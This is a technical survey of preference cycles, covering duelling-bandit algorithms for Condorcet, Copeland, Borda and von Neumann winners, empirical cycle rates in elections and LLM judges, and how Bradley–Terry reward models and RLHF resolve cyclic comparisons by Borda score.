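*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same target to evaluate AI agents, working only from comparisons already collected. Its method, NashEval, doesn't assume transitivity. It also corrects for a bias in Dudík and colleagues' approach, which estimates the preference matrix and then solves the game as if the estimate were exact.

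Large sets of options cause a similar difficulty even without context, because an unrestricted preference matrix has too many entries to learn. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) supports a bilinear model, in which each option has a list of features and the win probability depends on how pairs of features interact. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, this model can represent cycles. With 1,000 options and 20 features, it needs at most 190 numbers to describe 499,500 pairs. The saving depends on the features capturing what annotators care about.

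### Borda winners and random opponents

Learning a Borda winner also reduces to an ordinary bandit, and the reduction is simpler than for a Copeland winner. To get a reward for option i, the algorithm compares it once with a random opponent and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected reward is the Borda score. SCB needs many duels for each reward because it has to establish which option is more likely to win, but the Borda score is an average of win probabilities, so a single noisy result is enough.

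However, users also see the random opponent. In the original five-annotator example, the Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. Even if an algorithm always picks A, pairing it with a random opponent adds an average of 0.075 to strong regret per duel. Weak regret counts only the better of the two options, so the opponent adds none. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) uses Exp3 to choose one option, draws the other at random, and proves weak regret of order √(KT log K) even when preferences change over time.

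To limit strong regret, an algorithm has to stop using random opponents eventually. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proposes Borda-Confidence-Bound for the case where one option's average Borda score stays at least Δ ahead of every other's. The algorithm compares random pairs until one option is clearly best, then compares that option with itself. Its regret is of order K log T / Δ², compared with K log T / Δ for an ordinary bandit algorithm on a comparable problem. With Δ = 0.01, the difference is a factor of 100.

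Saha and colleagues show with an example that no algorithm can avoid most of this loss. Half the options are good and half are bad. Options in the same half tie with one another, and a good option beats a bad one 90% of the time. The Borda scores are about 0.7 for good options and 0.3 for bad ones. One good option is slightly better than the rest because it beats bad options with probability 0.9 + ε.

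Duels between good options give no clue as to which one this is, since they are all ties. The algorithm has to match good options with bad ones, and each such duel has regret of about 0.2. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² duels for each good option, so finding the best one costs about K/ε² in total. If the algorithm gives up and uses any good option, it loses about ε per step, or εT in total. The worst case is when these two costs are equal, at ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order

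K^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Ignoring constants, this is about 21,500 for ten options and a million steps, compared with about 3,200 at the √(KT) rate of an ordinary bandit.

The example also exposes a weakness of the Borda target. Every good option beats or ties all the others, so each is a von Neumann winner, and an algorithm looking for a von Neumann winner would not need to distinguish them. The Borda learner shows users thousands of bad options to find out which good option beats them most often. That makes sense only if how often a good option beats the bad ones matters for the application.

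### When preferences change over time

Saha and colleagues developed this example to study preferences that can change arbitrarily from one step to the next. They mention film recommendations, where tastes may vary by the hour. A Condorcet winner is a poor target because the same option would have to win at every step. But some option must have the highest total Borda score over the whole period, so regret against it is well defined.

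The Dueling-EXP3 algorithm draws both options independently from the same set of probabilities. After each duel, it estimates the Borda scores by dividing the result by the probabilities of drawing each of the two options. These estimates are right on average but can vary widely when the probabilities are small. To prevent this, the algorithm makes a fixed share of its choices uniformly at random (about 3% for ten options and a million steps). Its regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm.

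The T^(2/3) rate applies even when preferences don't change. The lower-bound example uses the same preferences at every step, and *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a T^(2/3) lower bound for fixed preferences that depend on the options' features.

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, extend the problem to systems where the pair shown also affects what happens next. For example, a recommendation may lead a user to a different page, where the system has to choose another pair. For T sessions of H steps each, with S possible situations, they prove that the best achievable regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or half as large in eight-step sessions, if the pairs had no effect on what came next.

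Dueling-EXP3's independent draws don't work in this setting. For example, a policy might show the pair (1,1) half the time and (2,2) the other half. Drawing each side separately would show option 1 against option 2 in half the duels and send users to different situations. Tsuchiya and colleagues instead draw each pair as a unit and include a small share of random pairs in every situation.

### Guarantees and weaknesses

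When a cycle comes from disagreement between users, a system that knows who is judging can also learn each user's preferences separately. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) assumes that each user has a Condorcet winner, but the group doesn't need one. It scores an option for each user by its chance of beating that user's favourite, then combines the scores using Nash social welfare, which multiplies them so that a very low score for one user counts heavily. This approach doesn't help if individual users have cyclic preferences.

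In the table below, N is the number of policies and s is the number of options in the von Neumann winner. The regret column omits constants and, except for Borda-Confidence-Bound, the gaps between options. Each algorithm's regret is measured against its own target, so the rates are directly comparable only between algorithms with the same target and kind of regret.

| Algorithm | Target | Main assumptions | Regret | Main weakness |
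|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | A Condorcet winner exists | K log T | Linear regret on a cycle |
| SAVAGE | Copeland winner | Fixed preferences, known T | K² log T | May have to settle almost every pair |
| CCB | Copeland winner | Fixed preferences, no ties, few winners with few losses | K² + K log T | Slow start with many options |
| SCB | Copeland winner | Fixed preferences, no ties, winners with few losses | K log K log T | Wastes duels on close contests between poor options |
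| Sparring with Exp3 | Von Neumann winner | None | √(KT log K) | Only the average mixture is reliable |
| Sparring with Tsallis-INF | Von Neumann winner | Fixed preferences | √((s − 1)T) + log T | Still √T without a Condorcet winner |
| Sparring Exp4.P | Von Neumann winner among policies | A finite set of policies | √(KT log N) | Stores a weight for every policy |
| SparringFPL, ProjectedGD | Von Neumann winner among policies | Contexts and preferences come from a fixed distribution; a good classifier is available | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (log N)^(1/3) | Needs a huge number of classifier calls |
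| Borda-Confidence-Bound | Borda winner | One option's average score stays ahead by Δ | K log T / Δ² | Shows random pairs until the winner is clear |
| Dueling-EXP3 | Borda winner | None | (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Never stops making random choices |
| Exp3 with a random opponent | Borda winner | None | √(KT log K), weak regret only | Shows a random option in every duel |

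## How often do cycles occur in real comparisons?

Cycles are rare in real elections. Studies of language models acting as judges report cycle rates between about 5% and 15%. There is almost no direct evidence on how often cycles occur when people compare chatbot responses. When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, a bandit algorithm's regret can grow as √T instead of log T.

### If every ranking is equally likely

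If three annotators each rank three options at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. The majority preference forms a cycle only if the three rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or the reverse of each. Either set can be divided among the annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

With more annotators, the chance rises towards a limit of about 8.8%. It also rises with the number of options. With very many annotators, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 18% for four options, 25% for five and 49% for ten.

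Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. A different assumption gives a similar figure for three options. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) let the share of the population holding each of the six rankings vary freely, and about 6% of the simulated populations had a cycle. Both figures are averages over imaginary populations, so they are useful mainly as benchmarks.

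### More responses, more cycles

A language model can write an unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so Liu and colleagues fix the number of annotators, m, at three or more and let the number of responses, n, grow.

This version of the Luce model allows some responses to be more popular than others by giving each a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until all are ranked. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which is called impartial culture. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, and the annotators must rank independently.

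Under these assumptions they prove two results:

chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

chance of a Condorcet winner ≈ n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up, and the second formula omits constants and logarithms.

With three annotators and equal weights, a cycle is almost certain somewhere among 300 responses. Suppose the responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, and the order within one group is independent of the order within another, so all 100 avoid one with probability (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The chance of having no cycle at all is even lower, because these groups are only 100 of the 4.5 million possible sets of three.

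The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls more slowly. With three annotators, it scales as the number of responses to the power −1/2, so quadrupling the responses halves it. If the annotators have equal weights, the chance is about 26% for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000. The exponent is −2/3 for five annotators and −1 for any even number, because a tie also prevents an option from being a Condorcet winner. Lisa Sauermann proved the rate for odd numbers of annotators with equal weights in 2022, and Liu and colleagues extended her result to unequal weights.

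### What shared opinion does to the theorems

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. Their theorems support this less than they seem to, because the cycles come from having few annotators.

In the Luce model, the probability that a random annotator prefers i to j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population therefore has no cycle, and one can appear only when a small panel misrepresents the population. If the weights all differ and the set of responses is fixed, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as annotators are added. Impartial culture is the exception because every pair is tied in the population, so adding annotators never settles the order.

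If a response has nine times the weight of each of its 1,000 rivals, each annotator prefers it to any given rival 90% of the time. A majority of a three-person panel prefers it 97.2% of the time, so on average about 28 rivals will beat it, and it will probably not be the Condorcet winner. With 101 annotators, the expected number of rivals that beat it is practically zero.

Even modest agreement among annotators makes cycles much less likely. Suppose each annotator holds one common ranking with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a ranking at random. With three annotators and three options, the chance of a cycle is 2.8%, compared with 5.6% when all rankings are random. As the number of annotators grows, the chance falls towards zero instead of rising towards 8.8%, because 75% of the population agrees with the common ranking on any given pair.

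Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero when a minority of annotators, such as one in a panel of five, depart from the model and have arbitrary rankings. But the others must still rank independently with bounded weights. This assumption is plausible for 1,000 similar poems from the same chatbot, but much less so for a mathematics question, where nearly everyone will rank the correct answers above the wrong ones.

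The theorems give good reason to worry about cycles when a small panel judges many responses. They don't show how often a whole population has cyclic preferences, which depends on whether people disagree in the particular pattern that produces a cycle.

### A cycle somewhere or a cycle at the top

If there are no ties, any cycle of more than three options contains a cycle of three, so researchers can look for cycles by checking sets of three. A cycle among poor options may not matter to someone who needs only the best one.

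Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the options always divide into tiers in exactly one way. Every option in a higher tier beats every option in a lower one, and each tier is either a single option or a group whose members form a cycle. If the top tier is a single option, that option is the Condorcet winner, even if there are cycles in lower tiers. Otherwise, the best options form a cycle.

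In the example with three annotators, equal weights and 300 responses, the probability of at least one cycle is above 99%, but there is still a Condorcet winner about 15% of the time. The expected share of triples (sets of three responses) that are cyclic is 5.6% regardless of the number of responses. A report that "5% of triples are cyclic" can therefore describe a large set of responses with a clear best option or one without.

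### The search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues compared the four kinds of winner on random sets of search rankers. They also found that the proportion of these sets with a Condorcet winner, and so a single option in the top tier, fell rapidly as the sets grew.

Noise is unlikely to be the main reason. With 400,000 simulated comparisons for each pair, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.08 percentage points, so even a 50.2% win rate can usually be distinguished from 50%.

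The result did depend on how the simulated users behaved. The researchers considered three models of clicking:

- A perfect user examines every document in the list.
- A navigational user wants one particular page and tends to stop after finding it.
- An informational user wants to learn about a topic and tends to keep reading even after a highly relevant document.

The full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner with perfect or navigational users, but not with informational users, the model that produced the rapid decline. Dudík and colleagues found the same decline when they repeated an earlier experiment but replaced its perfect users with informational ones, which they considered more realistic. Zoghi and colleagues suggest that informational users see more of each list, which gives more opportunity for cycles like those of the nontransitive dice.

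The evidence is weakest for large sets, which overlap so much that the experiment is close to a single observation. There are only 136 sets of 135 rankers, so the 10,000 draws of that size mostly repeat one another. There is only one set of 136, so the curve has to end at 0% for informational users and would have to end at 100% for the other two. A company comparing small changes to a good search engine, rather than single-feature rankers, might also get a different result.

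### Real elections

In *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014), Adrian Van Deemen collected 37 studies covering 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of the elections (9.4%). The true rate is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle.

Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann avoided much of this bias by taking every suitable group of three candidates from a collection of ranked ballots. This gave them 883 three-candidate contests, each with at least several hundred voters, and only 0.7% had a cycle.

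Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined more than 10,000 of its non-political polls. Around 17% of the polls with at least ten votes had no clear Condorcet winner, compared with about 2% of those with at least 100. That difference is expected if people largely agree and small groups represent them imperfectly. Large electorates can still have cycles. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found one in a survey of whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister in 1994.

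Political elections are an imperfect guide to how often cycles occur in comparisons of chatbot responses. Elections usually have few candidates, many voters and a left–right division that makes preferences roughly single-peaked. A prompt has many possible responses that differ in several ways, and a developer may ask only a few people to judge each pair. Having so few judges should by itself make observed cycles more common.

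### Cycle rates of language models as judges

A language model can judge every pair in a set cheaply, so most measurements of cycles among responses use model judges.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They used a sample of this dataset to test three language models as judges. Each model judged each pair three times at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, and the majority verdict counted. The rates at which the models violated transitivity were:

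| Judge | Violations | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

Whether these rates are high depends on how often random guessing would produce a cycle. Guessing on all three pairs would do so a quarter of the time. But Jahan and colleagues treat a set as testable only when the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so guessing on the third pair would complete a cycle half the time. This definition suggests that the rates cover only testable sets, in which case cycles make up a smaller share of all sets of three. They don't report how many sets they tested, so the precision of the rates is hard to judge.

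Some of the violations may come from position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, agreement with human preferences fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama but barely changed for GPT-4o, the most consistent judge. Despite its consistency, GPT-4o wasn't a much better judge, since all three models agreed with people about equally often.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and varied the order of the responses to reduce position bias. They found intransitivity in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. This fits the idea that judging by several criteria at once produces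 more cycles, although the difference is small. The paper names HelpSteer2 as a second dataset but gives figures only for UltraFeedback.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Jahan and colleagues. Tripathi and colleagues record a violation whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. If the judge could declare a tie, a tie between A and C would count as a violation even though it doesn't complete a cycle.

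Their main experiments suggest one source of such inconsistencies. They gave four judges pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. A judge that picks a winner between equally good responses has to use something else, such as how confident each response sounds. If it uses a different feature for each pair, or guesses, cycles will follow.

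Cycles also affect leaderboards that compare every chatbot with one fixed baseline. Suppose A beats the baseline 60% of the time and B beats it 55% of the time, but B beats A head to head. The leaderboard ranks A first, but a different baseline could put B first. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yi Xu and three co-authors showed that intransitive preferences in LLM judges make rankings depend on the baseline. They recommend comparing the chatbots with one another as well.

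### Testing model choices against a single noisy ranking

A cycle rate of 10% could come from stable cyclic preferences or from a judge that is often unsure. Asking each question many times can distinguish the two, as Chawla and colleagues did with seven open-weight models.

Besides the jokes and moral dilemmas, the study used two tasks with correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In each task, the models judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt, both orders of the items, and random letters as labels.

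The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It takes each set of three items, labels them i, j and k from the highest Borda score to the lowest, and calculates

shortfall = the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k), minus p(i,k)

A negative result counts as zero. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all 19,600 sets of three.

Random noise produces some shortfall even if the model has a single consistent ranking. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their Borda scores and never falls as the gap grows. They fitted this relationship without choosing its shape in advance, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

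The real shortfalls were nearly always larger than the simulated ones, even when the researchers tested each prompt version and each order separately. In these separate tests, the typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. For OLMo, the average shortfall was about nine percentage points greater than noise would explain.

This is strong evidence against a single noisy ranking, although the study uses Borda scores in place of the model's true scores, and the mathematical argument for doing so works best when the items are fairly close in strength. More importantly, a shortfall can occur without a cycle, so the study doesn't show how often cycles occur.

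### Do several rankings explain the inconsistencies?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes up to five rankings. For each comparison, it selects ranking k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it chooses between the two items by a coin flip, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores, s(k,i). The overall probability of choosing i over j is

p(i,j) = sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(s(k,i) − s(k,j))]

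where σ is the logistic function. The effective number of rankings is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. The fitted numbers were:

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
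| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0* | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers considered unreliable. Values close to 5 may also be unreliable, because the model allows at most five rankings and recovered them less accurately in tests on artificial data that contained five.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers removed all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing results. They did this five times, leaving out each pair once. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest improvements on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

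On the factual tasks, several rankings can just reflect a model's confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city. It came 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking but third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 13.8% of the sets of three cities that included Denver, compared with 5.7% overall.

The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. For example, it needed only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B's choices about half-lives, yet those choices had clearly failed the test for a single noisy ranking. Gemma may have used different criteria for different pairs or made related errors across comparisons. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish between related errors and multiple rankings.

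For the moral dilemmas, they also fitted the mixture to choices people made in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Choices in the largest component, which had 59% of the weight, tended to save children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Choices in the second, with 26%, tended to save doctors, executives and people obeying the law. The third component had the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking was similar to that of the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

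People can rank options differently without their majority preferences forming a cycle. If 59% of people held exactly the same ranking and always followed it, the majority would follow it on every pair. Real choices are noisier, so a cycle remains possible. Chawla and colleagues don't report a cycle rate for people or apply their test for a single noisy ranking to the human choices.

### Why human preference datasets can't settle the question

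None of these studies measures how often people's preferences among chatbot responses form cycles. Many large preference datasets can't be used to check, because they have only two responses for each prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

Other datasets rule out cycles by how they produce their labels. If an annotator ranks four responses and the developer converts the ranking into six comparisons, those comparisons can't form a cycle. SHP-2, the largest source for LFQA-HP-1M, pairs comments from sites such as Reddit and treats the later comment as preferred if it has the higher score. Labels based on scores can't form a cycle either, even if the readers' preferences do.

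Datasets in which people judge all three pairs separately are more useful, but one label per pair is still too little. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair, and compare two populations:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance that three labels form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ranking A, B, C | 75% | 75% | 51% | 31% |
| Majority cycle | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

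The two populations produce almost the same labels, even though the first has no cycle and the second has the strongest cycle that consistent annotators can produce with equal majorities. Collecting single labels for thousands of prompts would give a precise average, but that average could still come from close contests, real cycles or both.

The remedy is to ask many people to compare the same few responses. Establishing a 60% majority with reasonable confidence takes about 100 judgements per pair, so a set of three responses, which form three pairs, needs about 300. The 40,500 comparisons that *RRC* used from HelpSteer3 would be enough for only 135 such sets. Developers have little reason to collect comparisons this way, because a reward model usually learns more from a variety of prompts.

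Researchers sometimes build cyclic datasets to test whether a model can learn them. For example, they can take responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, use a different quality to decide each pair in a set of three, and keep only the sets that form cycles. Such a dataset is a fair test of what a model can represent, but it can't be used to estimate how often annotators would produce the same cycles.

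## What does a reward model learn from cyclic comparisons?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it ranks the responses even when the comparisons contain a cycle. If the dataset contains every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score, the ranking follows the Borda count. For the five annotators, this puts A first, although a majority prefers C to A. Policy training can then make the chatbot almost certain to write A, even if A's score is only slightly higher.

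### What scores can represent

Liu and colleagues start with a weak requirement. Scores capture the majority preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher by any margin. They prove that, when no two responses tie, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

If the comparisons contain a cycle, no scores can match all of them, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and eventually return to an earlier response, completing a cycle. Since there are no ties, the unbeaten response beats all the others, so it can have the highest score. Repeating the argument for the remaining responses gives each of them a score.

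The Bradley–Terry model requires much more, because the difference between two responses' scores, s(i) − s(j), must equal the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j. These differences cancel around any loop of responses, so the log-odds must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this total to measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of scores. For the five annotators, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which add up to about 2.2.

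The log-odds around a loop can add up to a nonzero total even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 match every majority preference, but the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to about 1.3, so no Bradley–Terry scores can match all three probabilities. The best fit ranks the responses correctly but predicts that A beats B about 60% of the time and C about 70%, the reverse of the actual rates.

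### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Suppose there are n responses to one prompt, the dataset contains every pair equally often, and response i beats response j in a share p(i,j) of their comparisons. The reward model gives each response i a score s(i) and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(s(i) − s(j)), where σ is the logistic function.

1. The average loss on the pair i and j is

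   −p(i,j) log σ(s(i) − s(j)) − p(j,i) log σ(s(j) − s(i))

2. If s(i) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(s(i) − s(j)) − p(i,j), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
3. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of i's opponents. So, for every response i,

   sum over j ≠ i of σ(s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j ≠ i of p(i,j)

The right-hand side is n − 1 times i's Borda score. The model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even if it is wrong about every individual pair.
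4. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(s(i)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − s(j)) over all n responses. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof doesn't use transitivity, so it works for any preference matrix, but it assumes that the model can adjust each response's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) stress in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the match with Borda holds only for such unrestricted reward functions. A neural network's scores are linked through its shared parameters, so a real reward model satisfies this assumption only approximately.

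The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. If a response never loses, raising its score always reduces the loss, so the best score is infinite. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the condition that rules this out. Whenever the responses are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. The scores are then unique up to adding the same constant to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) instead adds a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution for any data and doesn't change the Borda order.

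### From Zermelo to RLHF

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model and a way to fit it in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to Zermelo too, and list several later rediscoveries. But these early authors assumed that the model had generated the probabilities, in which case there is a true ranking and the Borda count is one way to find it.

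The equation matters more when the model is wrong, because it shows which ranking the fit will produce. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF with this case in mind. They were interested in data whose verdicts depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging.

Zermelo's algorithm makes the connection with Borda easy to see. It gives each response a positive strength, equal to e^s, and repeatedly updates it:

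new strength of i = i's wins / sum over j of [comparisons between i and j / (strength of i + strength of j)]

Suppose each of the five annotators judges every pair once. Then A wins six of its ten comparisons, C wins five and B wins four. Starting from equal strengths of 1, the first update gives A a strength of 6 / (5/2 + 5/2) = 1.2, C a strength of 1.0 and B a strength of 0.8. These are twice the Borda scores. Later updates spread the strengths out a little more, to about 1.31 for A and 0.76 for B when C's strength is rescaled to 1.

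### The five annotators' scores

Taking logarithms gives fitted scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The scores imply these win rates:

| Comparison | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 60% | 43% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The model correctly predicts that A beats B, but it reverses the other two majorities. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

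Any ranking of the three responses must contradict at least one majority, but the fitted ranking, A, C, B, contradicts two. It agrees with only 53% of the individual verdicts, while A, B, C and C, A, B would each agree with 60%. Minimizing the logistic loss matches each response's predicted average win rate to its observed one, rather than maximizing agreement with the verdicts. A ranks first because it beats B so heavily that its average win rate is the highest.

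All three predictions in the table are too low by the same amount, about 17 percentage points. This follows from step 3. If the model underestimates A against B, it must overestimate A against C by the same amount to match A's average win rate, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. Raising or lowering all three win rates round the loop by equal amounts therefore doesn't change the fitted scores. A population with win rates of 63%, 43% and 43% would have no cycle, and a majority would prefer A to C and C to B. The reward model would learn the same scores from that population as from the five annotators.

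The symmetric cycle, in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, is an extreme case. All three Borda scores are 1/2, so the fitted scores are equal. The model would learn the same scores from annotators who couldn't tell the responses apart.

The loss roughly indicates how much information the scores miss. Giving all three responses the same score produces an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. The fitted scores reduce it to 0.675, while predicting with the true probabilities would reduce it to 0.615. The best possible scores therefore achieve less than a quarter of the available improvement.

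Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss due to cycles for any scoring whose predictions are no more extreme than the true probabilities. The bound grows with the square of the sum of the log-odds around each cycle. They also show that a reward model with more detailed features can have more loss from cycles. For example, a model whose features can't distinguish A from C must give them the same score, and the cycle doesn't appear in its representation of the comparisons. With more detailed features, the model can distinguish all three responses but has to fit a cycle that no scores can reproduce.

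In tests on jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. A sufficiently flexible model can ignore features that don't help, so with unlimited data and perfect training, adding features can't raise its best total loss, even when preferences are cyclic. The higher loss with more features must therefore come from limits on the data, the model or the training.

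### Reversals without a cycle

A reward model's ranking can also go against the majority when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. The second is worth 3 points to 90% of people and 1 point to the rest, and the third is worth 2 points to everyone. The first response is the Condorcet winner, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. It also has the highest average value, at 6 points compared with 2.8 and 2, but a reward model can still rank another response above it.

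The reward model nevertheless puts the second response first, because 90% of people prefer it to the third. The fitted scores imply that the first response beats the second only 46% of the time, instead of the actual 60%. The model can't learn from the comparisons that the first response is worth so much to the people who like it.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the earlier example in which the Borda count picks a compromise. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. RLHF would favour red, even though most of the group likes blue best.

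### Changing the pairs changes the winner

The result so far depends on having every pair in the dataset equally often. Pásztor and colleagues use the same three rankings to show that the winner can change if one pair is missing. With only two pairs, there are two gaps between scores to choose and two win rates to match, so the model fits the data perfectly. It then fills in the missing pair by multiplying the odds. For the five annotators, the results are:

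| Missing pair | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A beats C 86% of the time | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 69% of the time | 20% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 86% of the time | 40% |

Each response ranks first in one of the three datasets. A developer who checked the reward model against more comparisons of the same two pairs would find no errors, because the model is wrong only about the pair that nobody compared.

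Even when the dataset contains all three pairs, the winner can depend on how often each pair is compared. If A and C are compared more often than the other pairs, C's score rises relative to A's because C wins most of the extra comparisons. The two scores are equal when A and C are compared exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, and C comes first when they are compared more often than that.

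In RLHF, the mix of pairs usually depends on what the language model writes. Halpern and colleagues therefore state the theorem for pairs of responses drawn independently from some distribution. The fitted scores then follow a Borda score in which the opponent comes from the same distribution. If the model writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the scores are 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C. B ranks first because it is usually compared with C, which it beats.

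The three Borda scores are equal only when the model writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Each response then wins half its comparisons on average. These are the proportions of the von Neumann winner, which ties with every response in the cycle. The reward model gives all three the same score, so policy training can't raise the reward by changing the proportions. For any other mix, at least one response has a Borda score above 1/2, and training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring response.

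### How policy training magnifies a small gap

Ideally, policy training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, and the scores come from an equal number of comparisons for each pair, the trained policy is:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 25% | 33% |
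| 0.1 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002% | 0.4% |

A's score is only 0.27 higher than C's, but at β = 0.05 the policy produces A about 230 times as often as C. If users compared the policy's responses with C, they would prefer C 60% of the time.

The trained policy still depends on the starting model. If the starting model wrote C 1,000 times as often as A, the trained policy would write C about four times as often as A. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that follows the Borda order, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal solution.

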